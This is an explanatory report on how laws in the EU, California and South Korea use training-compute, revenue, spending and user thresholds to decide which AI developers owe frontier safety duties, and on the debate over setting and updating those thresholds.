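# Revenue and compute thresholds that exempt smaller AI developers from frontier safety duties

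## What the thresholds measure and why laws exempt smaller developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, and since 2023 governments in Europe and the United States have written safety rules for those companies that don't apply to the rest of the software industry. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes treating the most advanced systems as a separate legal category as one of the few concrete points on which industry and government have mostly agreed. By August 2026, three American states had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks and Congress was weighing several measures, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Legislators have mostly decided which developers owe the new duties by setting thresholds for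 the number of operations used to train a model, annual revenue, spending on AI development, or number of users.

Frontier safety duties aim at severe harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They differ from law to law, but the usual ones are:

- writing and publishing a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them;
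- testing the model for dangerous abilities and disclosing the results;
- notifying an authority that a model above the line exists or is in training;
- protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run it, from theft;
- reporting serious incidents after release;
- protecting employees who raise the alarm;
- in the strictest versions, letting an outside auditor check the company's claims against non-public records.

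Most frontier safety duties are procedural. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. That objection comes from the American debate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them.

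One reason laws exempt smaller developers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety framework takes lawyers and engineers a good deal of time to write, even at a company with forty employees. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $10 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Audits add to the burden on small companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports more auditing but accepts that small startups without the capacity for even a light audit might forgo launching products.

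Legislators also tend to assume that only a few models pose severe risks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Regulators have few staff who understand the technology, so overseeing harmless companies leaves less time for those that may pose severe risks. Outside help is scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ perhaps a few hundred people full time on frontier safety evaluation.

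The two arguments for exempting smaller developers do not cover the same companies. If the concern is the cost of compliance, the law should exempt developers with little money, whereas if the reason is that most models are harmless, it should exempt weak models regardless of who owns them. A startup with little revenue and a very capable model deserves an exemption under the first argument but not the second, and much of the dispute over thresholds is about whether to exempt such startups.

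### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and the count is a total rather than a speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 operations. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to perform 10^26 operations.

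Nobody has to meter the chips to get a figure. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers usually estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

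Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in American laws.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters. If 50 billion are active for each token and the developer trains on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (5×10^10) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^24, which is below both thresholds. The estimate would be the same even if the model had 500 billion parameters in total.

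That second figure is close enough to 10^25 that the choice of which compute to count could determine whether the model reaches the threshold. The formula covers the main training run, or pre-training. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning (adjusting the model based on its scores on practice tasks). Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out, partly because fine-tuning usually came to about 1 percent of pre-training compute. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training made up 10 to 20 percent of total compute, and expected the share to grow. At 10 percent, the mixture-of-experts model reaches exactly 10^25, and at 20 percent it exceeds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list other questions a statute would have to settle, such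 as whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data and whether a failed run that engineers restart from a saved copy counts twice.

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions to replace them. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then, California legislators had borrowed the 10^26 figure for a state bill.

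Supporters of the California bill mostly defended the 10^26 threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The threshold is not based on an experiment, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nothing in the machine-learning literature singles out models above it as especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Four kinds of threshold

| Threshold | What it stands in for | When the developer can know | Who can check |
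|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | How capable the model is, and so how risky | Roughly before training, precisely once training ends | Cloud providers, from billing records; otherwise the developer alone |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the financial year closes | Accountants and tax authorities |
| Spending | How serious an attempt the company is making at the frontier | Roughly from the budget, finally when the books close | Accountants, once the law defines which costs count |
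| Users | How many people a failure would reach | After release | The developer, from its own logs; outsiders can mostly only estimate |

A compute threshold serves as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to go with lower training error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say none of these links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy". Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts, so the law can require precautions during training, such as stronger security around the weights.

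Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold exempts small firms without mentioning size. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and those for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, counts this automatic exemption as an advantage for competition. But the exemption weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.1 years. If that pace held, the $70 million run would cost about $17.5 million after 4.2 years, and the threshold would cover companies that nobody had in mind when the law passed.

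A developer's compute use is harder to verify than to calculate. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates those records as usable today. The records do not cover developers that own their data centres or split a run between providers. Ansari found that regulators in the EU and under the American order relied on developers' self-reported compute figures.

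Revenue is easier to verify than compute but reveals less about the model. Accountants have established ways to measure it, and fraudulent reporting carries penalties. However, a lab funded by investors may train a powerful model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with billions in sales may have only a basic chatbot. Annual revenue is also known only after the year ends, so a company that finishes a training run in March may not learn until the following January whether it owed duties for it.

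"Spending" covers two different tests. One measures the cost of training a single model, for which California's vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million. The other measures a company's total spending on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending avoids much of the timing problem, since a company knows its own budget. A company could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its budget among several companies with the same owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried by this, because banking and labour law already have tests for common control and so few companies work at the frontier that others would notice. Statutes address this risk by counting affiliates, meaning companies that control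 the developer, are controlled by it or share a parent with it.

User counts come closest to measuring how far damage would spread if a widely used model failed. But they don't work for duties that apply before release, and they are unreliable for models that anyone can download, since the developer may not know how many people run a copy.

### "And" tests and "or" tests

When a law uses more than one threshold, whether it joins them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the figures. For its fuller set of duties, California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Suppose a large laboratory passes both tests, a well-funded startup passes only the compute test, a retailer passes only the revenue test, and a university spin-off passes neither. A law that joins the tests with "and" covers only the laboratory, while one that uses "or"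 also covers the startup and the retailer.

Joining two thresholds with "and" covers fewer developers than joining them with "or", and neither is the safer choice in general. Legislators use "and" when they want to protect small firms. After critics of SB 1047 objected that falling prices would push ordinary models over the 10^26 compute threshold, an amendment required that a model also cost at least $100 million. Legislators who worry about gaps use "or", so that a company that falls below one threshold is still covered if it meets the other.

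The choice between an "and" test and an "or" test also affects timing. Under an "and" test, a developer does not know it is covered until it knows that it meets both the revenue and compute thresholds, so the law loses some of the early warning that made compute attractive. Under an "or" test, the duties can begin as soon as the developer knows that it meets either threshold.

### The two errors

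Any threshold covers some developers whose models are harmless and misses some whose models are dangerous, errors that Brundage and colleagues call false positives and false negatives. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a measure that tracks danger more closely.

Over-coverage wastes companies' money and the regulator's attention. How much that matters depends on the duty. Publishing a document the company already keeps for internal use costs little, while a full audit could force a company to abandon a product. Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude that crude measures should trigger only cheap duties, such as notification and testing, and that expensive ones should apply only once there is evidence about the particular model. They would also set the threshold higher where the duties are stricter.

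The standard example of under-coverage is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. This is partly because reasoning models do better when they have longer to work on a problem. That work uses inference compute, the computing a model does when it answers, which is not counted in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute thresholds, found none that bases a duty on inference compute.

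The example shows that training compute ranks models badly, though people who cite it sometimes claim slightly more. It does not show that a dangerous developer escaped the law's duties, because OpenAI also builds much larger models, and a law that puts duties on a company once any of its models crosses the threshold could cover its smaller models too. The harder case is a company whose only strong model is below the threshold.

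A law could apply to models with dangerous abilities directly, instead of using revenue or compute as a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding them would subject the developers to the law. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to stay just below them (economists call the resulting cluster of firms bunching). But a company that limits compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, while one that avoids testing still has the stronger model and knows less about it.

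### The California Report's advice

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academics for advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out the following June. It has a chapter on thresholds but takes no position on any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues start from the rule that the measure should match the purpose. Legislators who want to shield startups can use headcount or revenue. Those who want to prevent misuse of a particular ability should look at test results for that ability, and those who fear large-scale disruption should look at how widely people use the model. Practical questions come second: when the figure becomes known, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can verify it. Citing an earlier AI rule in New York, Bommasani and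 colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

Bommasani and colleagues then argue against generic measures of company size, because small organisations, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also small by headcount. A size test can also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Bommasani and colleagues would not rely on training compute alone either, but they see a use for it as an easy first screen. They consider test results and observed impact more promising for safety policy but not yet ready, because there is no agreement on which tests to trust and developers of downloadable models cannot see who uses their models.

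The same chapter that offers revenue as the natural way to protect startups calls company-level thresholds "generally undesirable". The two statements are consistent only if protecting startups and managing severe risk are separate aims that may need separate tests, so the report offers little support to a legislator who wants one number to do both. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the draft, preferred compute combined with other measures to company-level tests. It added that any threshold will become obsolete, so the power to update it quickly matters more than the initial figure. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to be able to replace the measure itself, not just update the figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal centre to write a definition based on capabilities that changes with the technology.

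Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for regulating companies three weeks after the California Report. It answers part of the objection to size tests, because a threshold on AI spending would exempt the supermarket chain, however large its sales. The same threshold would also exempt a developer that gets close to the frontier while spending little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this, and expect that if dangerous abilities spread to many such developers, society will have to focus on hardening critical infrastructure. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should treat risky systems behind the frontier.

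## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to models mainly on the basis of training compute, regardless of the developer's revenue or headcount. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also extend those duties to models below the threshold, which partly addresses the problem of risky systems behind the frontier. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products, have applied since 2 August 2025.

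Those rules come in two tiers. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk have the frontier safety duties.

### How the presumption works

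Article 51 gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. One is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The other is a decision by the Commission that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations. Benchmarks and other tests can also establish that a model has these capabilities, so a provider can't treat a count of 9×10^24 as proof that its model is exempt.

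Whether a model near the threshold exceeds it can depend on what counts as "cumulative" compute. Under a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law, the total includes computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment. That includes post-training, which Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving out. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. They admit that they probably wouldn't have predicted this a year earlier. They recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies.

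A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission. Article 52 allows two weeks from when the model meets the condition or from when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company usually knows beforehand, because training runs of this size need a budget and a reserved cluster of chips. Erben and colleagues place that moment between one and four weeks before the main training run begins. If a company decides on 1 March to use 2×10^25 operations and starts training on 22 March, its notification is due by 15 March, a week before training starts.

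A notification made that early contains little information about risk, because nobody can test an untrained model. Erben and colleagues recommend three filings instead of one, made when the company allocates the compute, when training ends, and when the model is final. They also recommend that companies report the length of the run, the number and type of chips, how fully they expect to use those chips, and the basic design of the model. The Commission could then estimate total compute both from the hardware and from the model's size and data, and ask questions if the two estimates differed.

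The provider may try to rebut the presumption in its notification, but it must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects the argument to be based on the model's capabilities. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

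A company with a video generator above the threshold could argue that the model can't help anyone design a pathogen. But the Commission also counts disinformation at scale among the systemic risks, and a good video generator might contribute to that. A company with an ordinary language model just above 10^25 operations may have an easier argument. High-impact capabilities are judged relative to the best models of the day, so its case gets stronger as better models are released.

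### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 13*. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. Later criteria cover what the model can do and how many people and businesses use it.

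In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission acknowledged that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The Commission has since added a preliminary view that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

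This power could reach a company whose only strong model falls below the compute threshold, but it works less automatically than the presumption. Above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission and prove that its model is safe enough to escape the category. Below it, the Commission must find the model and make the case itself, which takes staff. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced and warned that the EU's code of practice for these models could prove marginal if models were wrongly classified.

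A designated provider can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

### What providers owe, whatever their size

The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises the extra duties under Article 55. Providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse.

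These duties do not depend on the size of the company, so a forty-person startup with a model above 10^25 operations owes the same ones as Google. The expense of training gives small firms some protection, but a startup with a good funding round could afford the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that models from two startups, Inflection and Mistral, were trained with 10^25 operations or more.

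The Act makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which under the EU's definition have fewer than 250 employees. Most of the allowances concern a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, extended several of them to small mid-cap enterprises, which are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees. Both groups may now submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, on a form that the Commission must produce. The system of internal checks that the Act requires must be proportionate to the provider's size, and SMEs may simplify parts of it if they have no partner or linked companies. This condition stops a large group from using a small subsidiary to get the relief.

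The European Union explained the extension in a recital, which says that small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar administrative burdens. Legislators also wanted to ease the transition for companies that outgrow the SME definition. The extension aims to soften the sudden loss of relief by delaying it. A company now loses most of the relief when it outgrows the small mid-cap definition, by which point it has more staff and revenue to absorb the cost.

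The Omnibus did not change Articles 51, 52 and 55, so a small mid-cap with a model above 10^25 operations gets no relief from the systemic-risk duties. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, Article 99 caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to small mid-caps. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, sets the cap at the higher of the same two amounts for companies of every size.

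A company with an annual turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, or 3 percent of its turnover, for breaking a high-risk rule. For neglecting its duties on a general-purpose model, it could be fined up to €15 million, or three quarters of its turnover. The Commission can fine less than the maximum, but the EU has still given small companies the least protection in the part of the Act that deals with the most capable models.

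### How many models are above 10^25

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations. The number has almost certainly grown since. Another 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they exceed it. Epoch counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model.

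The count is uncertain because most of the estimates behind it are rough. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, typically because the developer had published the model's size and the amount of training data. It rates 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute to work out how scores rise with training. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives an estimate of 1.6×10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but an error of that size could put the true figure at about 7×10^24, below the threshold.

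Inflection-2.5 is a close case. Its developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4×10^24 operations on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch nonetheless lists the model at 1.0×10^25 because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model with a reported figure of 10^25. Providers know their own numbers, but the Commission faces this uncertainty if it wants to find a company that should have notified it but didn't.

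The best published forecast concerns 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest. Its median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 with less investment and rises to 528 in a boom. The EU's current threshold is lower, so it would cover more models in each scenario.

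### The calls to raise the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by the summer of 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported raising it because AI had advanced so quickly since legislators chose the figure.

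The most detailed case came from six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models, which the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced in October 2025. They covered training compute, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks, and a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The studies express the experts' views, not the Commission's position.

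The study on compute, by Erben and colleagues including Heim, partly continues Heim's earlier defence of compute thresholds. It recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission can only examine a limited number properly. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

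Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have excluded most of the models on Epoch's mid-2025 list. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, and the Claude figure is speculative. But the new threshold might not have lasted long. If Epoch's median forecast is right, around 30 models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is more than Erben and colleagues wanted to cover.

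They recognise that any fixed number will go out of date, and suggest reviews twice a year. They also describe a threshold that would automatically stay at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025, with Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 4.6×10^25. A moving threshold would keep the law focused on the frontier, but a developer could no longer work out its duties from its own plans. A rival's larger training run could move the developer out of the strict tier, and the developer might not know the size of that run.

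There is also an argument for lowering the threshold. As engineers learn to train models more efficiently, the same abilities need less compute, so a threshold meant to catch a certain level of ability has to fall. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but weigh it against the regulator's limited capacity and the possibility that society adapts to abilities that were once alarming. Which way to move the threshold depends on its purpose. The Commission should raise it as the frontier advances if the aim is to examine each new generation of models when it first appears, but lower it if the aim is to cover every model that could help someone attack a power grid. Lowering it will mean supervising many more companies.

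The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, which is a measure the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

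The Commission has been slow to use this power. It promised to brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which may be why the Omnibus doesn't mention it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, although good criteria are needed to cover the models that the threshold is known to miss.

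Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the coming months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the original figure, which dates from 2023, and the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable the following month.

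### Compute as a proxy for risk

The wider debate over compute thresholds began in 2024, when Heim and Koessler published their defence in May and the computer scientist Sara Hooker published a critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, soon afterwards. According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Developments since then have given critics more arguments.

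The oldest objection to the threshold is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI notes that estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.8 to 5.3 times. If a model needed 10^25 operations in 2023, a developer could match its performance three years later with about 1.7×10^24 operations at the slow rate or about 7×10^22 at the fast rate, both well below the threshold. The range is too wide to base a schedule for lowering the threshold on, but even its lower end makes 10^25 a poor marker for any fixed level of ability.

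The EU counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer doesn't escape the threshold by using more of it at that stage. But Erben and colleagues find that modest amounts of post-training can greatly improve particular skills, and that the choice of technique may matter more than the amount of compute. Total compute roughly predicts how well a model will do across many tasks, but it is a much worse predictor for any single task. Regulators tend to worry about single tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

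Inference compute, which helped o1-mini outperform many frontier models, is even harder to fit into the law. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass but only 10^24 if it can sample repeatedly. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, but the direction of the effect is well established. No one can tell from the training run how much inference compute customers will later use.

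Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), writing for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from members that included Amazon and Microsoft, object to the threshold on competition and legal design grounds. As CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* summarises it, the EU began with rules based on how people use AI and then added a parallel regime based on training compute, which could favour particular technologies and business models without reliably identifying the riskiest ones. A developer that gets good results from a small model by using a lot of computation when it runs would owe fewer duties than a rival with an equally capable large model. Amazon and Microsoft have an interest in how the threshold treats their models, but the point holds regardless.

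Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these facts and argue that the alternatives are worse. Compute is known in advance and relatively hard to dispute. A company and a regulator can argue for months about whether a test shows dangerous ability, but they have less room to disagree about the number of chips and the length of the run. Compute also still correlates with general ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly go with lower error in predicting text. They add that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to cut budgets, so the most capable models at any moment still tend to be among those with the most compute.

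This reply works well for a law meant to identify the frontier, but less well for one meant to identify every model above a certain level of danger, because the developers who benefit most from algorithmic progress are those behind the frontier with smaller budgets. "Hard to dispute" also needs qualification, since Erben and colleagues say that no standard method exists for counting compute across different kinds of model, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand records from cloud providers.

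Crossing 10^25 operations triggers a duty to mitigate risks as well as a duty to notify, whereas Heim and Koessler advise attaching only light duties to a measure as crude as compute. The right to rebut the presumption brings the Act closer to their advice, but only if the Commission is willing to accept good arguments. The power to designate models below the threshold does the same, if the Commission has the staff to look for them.

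### South Korea's separate tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses training compute to help determine which systems are subject to safety duties. It also uses revenue and user numbers to help determine which foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea to deal with the government. The Act leaves the figures to a presidential decree, which the government can change more easily than the statute.

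Because the tests are separate, low revenue doesn't excuse a company from the safety duties. A small foreign laboratory with a very large training run could have those duties without having to appoint a representative. A foreign company with many Korean users and a modest model could need a representative but be exempt from the safety duties.

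## California's SB 1047 and the campaign by startups and their investors

The EU's strictest duties have no exemption for small developers. California's legislature included one in SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. The bill combined a compute threshold with a spending threshold, which Wiener added to exempt startups. Many startups and their investors still campaigned against the bill.

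According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, it would also have needed an outside audit every year.

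### The $100 million cost floor

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Salaries and data didn't count toward the $100 million. The developer had to price the computing at average market rates for cloud services when training started, so a company with its own data centres couldn't get under the threshold by citing lower costs.

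Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a run of 1.2×10^26 operations costs $84 million, so SB 1047's cost test would have exempted the model even though it passes the compute test. A run of 1.5×10^26 operations costs $105 million, so the bill would have covered the model.

The bill that the state Senate passed in May 2024, by 32 votes to 1 according to Fortune (2024), did not include the cost test. It covered a model trained with 10^26 operations, or one expected to be about as capable as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. In June, Wiener removed the second criterion and added the $100 million floor to the first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that these changes severely weakened the bill.

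Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, said he added the floor to avoid covering startups by accident. He described models costing more than $100 million as the work of "only large labs, not startups". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes him as saying the amended bill would leave startups free to innovate "without any new burdens".

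### Who could change the numbers

The final bill treated the two thresholds differently, requiring the Government Operations Agency, a California state body, to update the compute threshold by regulation by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, industry and open-source developers. If it missed the first deadline, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until it acted.

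A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. The governor would appoint five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

The $100 million floor would have risen with California's consumer price index from 2026, and any other change would have required a new law. This would have protected small developers better than the compute threshold. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^24, a new model whose training compute cost $30 million would still have been exempt. The floor would also have stopped the agency from covering a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

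### Would the threshold catch more startups over time?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that the exemption for startups would not last. It wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence, it said that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over that amount to pay for training.

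This evidence doesn't support the claim, because raising $100 million for training is different from spending it on one run. A company also has to pay for data, failed experiments and later models, and the bill counted only the computing for a single model. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. If he was right, no developer of any size had released a model the bill would have covered.

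Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that at least three models already exceeded 3×10^25 operations, compared with none 16 months earlier. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and thought OpenAI's GPT-4 probably did too. But in the bill, 3×10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three developers had trained new models, for which the threshold was 10^26.

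The letter then cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little rise in cost. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would now apply to smartphones. This is a good objection to a threshold that counts only operations, but the number of operations needed to reach the cost floor rises as computing gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler expect, the floor would correspond to about 1.4×10^26 operations in mid-2024 and 3.3×10^26 by the start of 2027, before any adjustment for inflation.

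Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, gave algorithmic progress as another reason to expect wider coverage. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), he argued that developers would soon match a model trained with 10^26 operations using far less compute, so the threshold would expand to cover many more models. His argument fit the version the Senate passed, which covered models with similar capabilities. After the June amendment, a developer that reached the same capabilities with less compute would more easily have stayed exempt.

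The growth argument is stronger when based on rising budgets. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, training spending must grow by a factor of about 2.9 a year to keep pace. At that rate, a company that spent $20 million on its largest run in 2024 would spend about $170 million two years later, and the bill would cover its new model. Some companies exempt in 2024 would therefore have become covered, but only by spending far more than most startups ever raise.

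Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents startups in policy debates, made a more moderate version of the argument. It accepted that the amended thresholds were an improvement, but it didn't trust regulators to keep the compute threshold at a sensible level. It feared they might raise the threshold as frontier models used more compute, or lower it as developers learned to build capable models with less. The concern about lowering it was reasonable, although the fixed floor on training costs would have limited the effect on new models.

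Midha also complained that nobody had defined training costs, and asked whether they included researchers' salaries, data, earlier runs and human feedback. The June amendment had already settled part of this by counting only the market price of the computing, but it left unclear whether earlier or failed runs counted.

### Liability and open models

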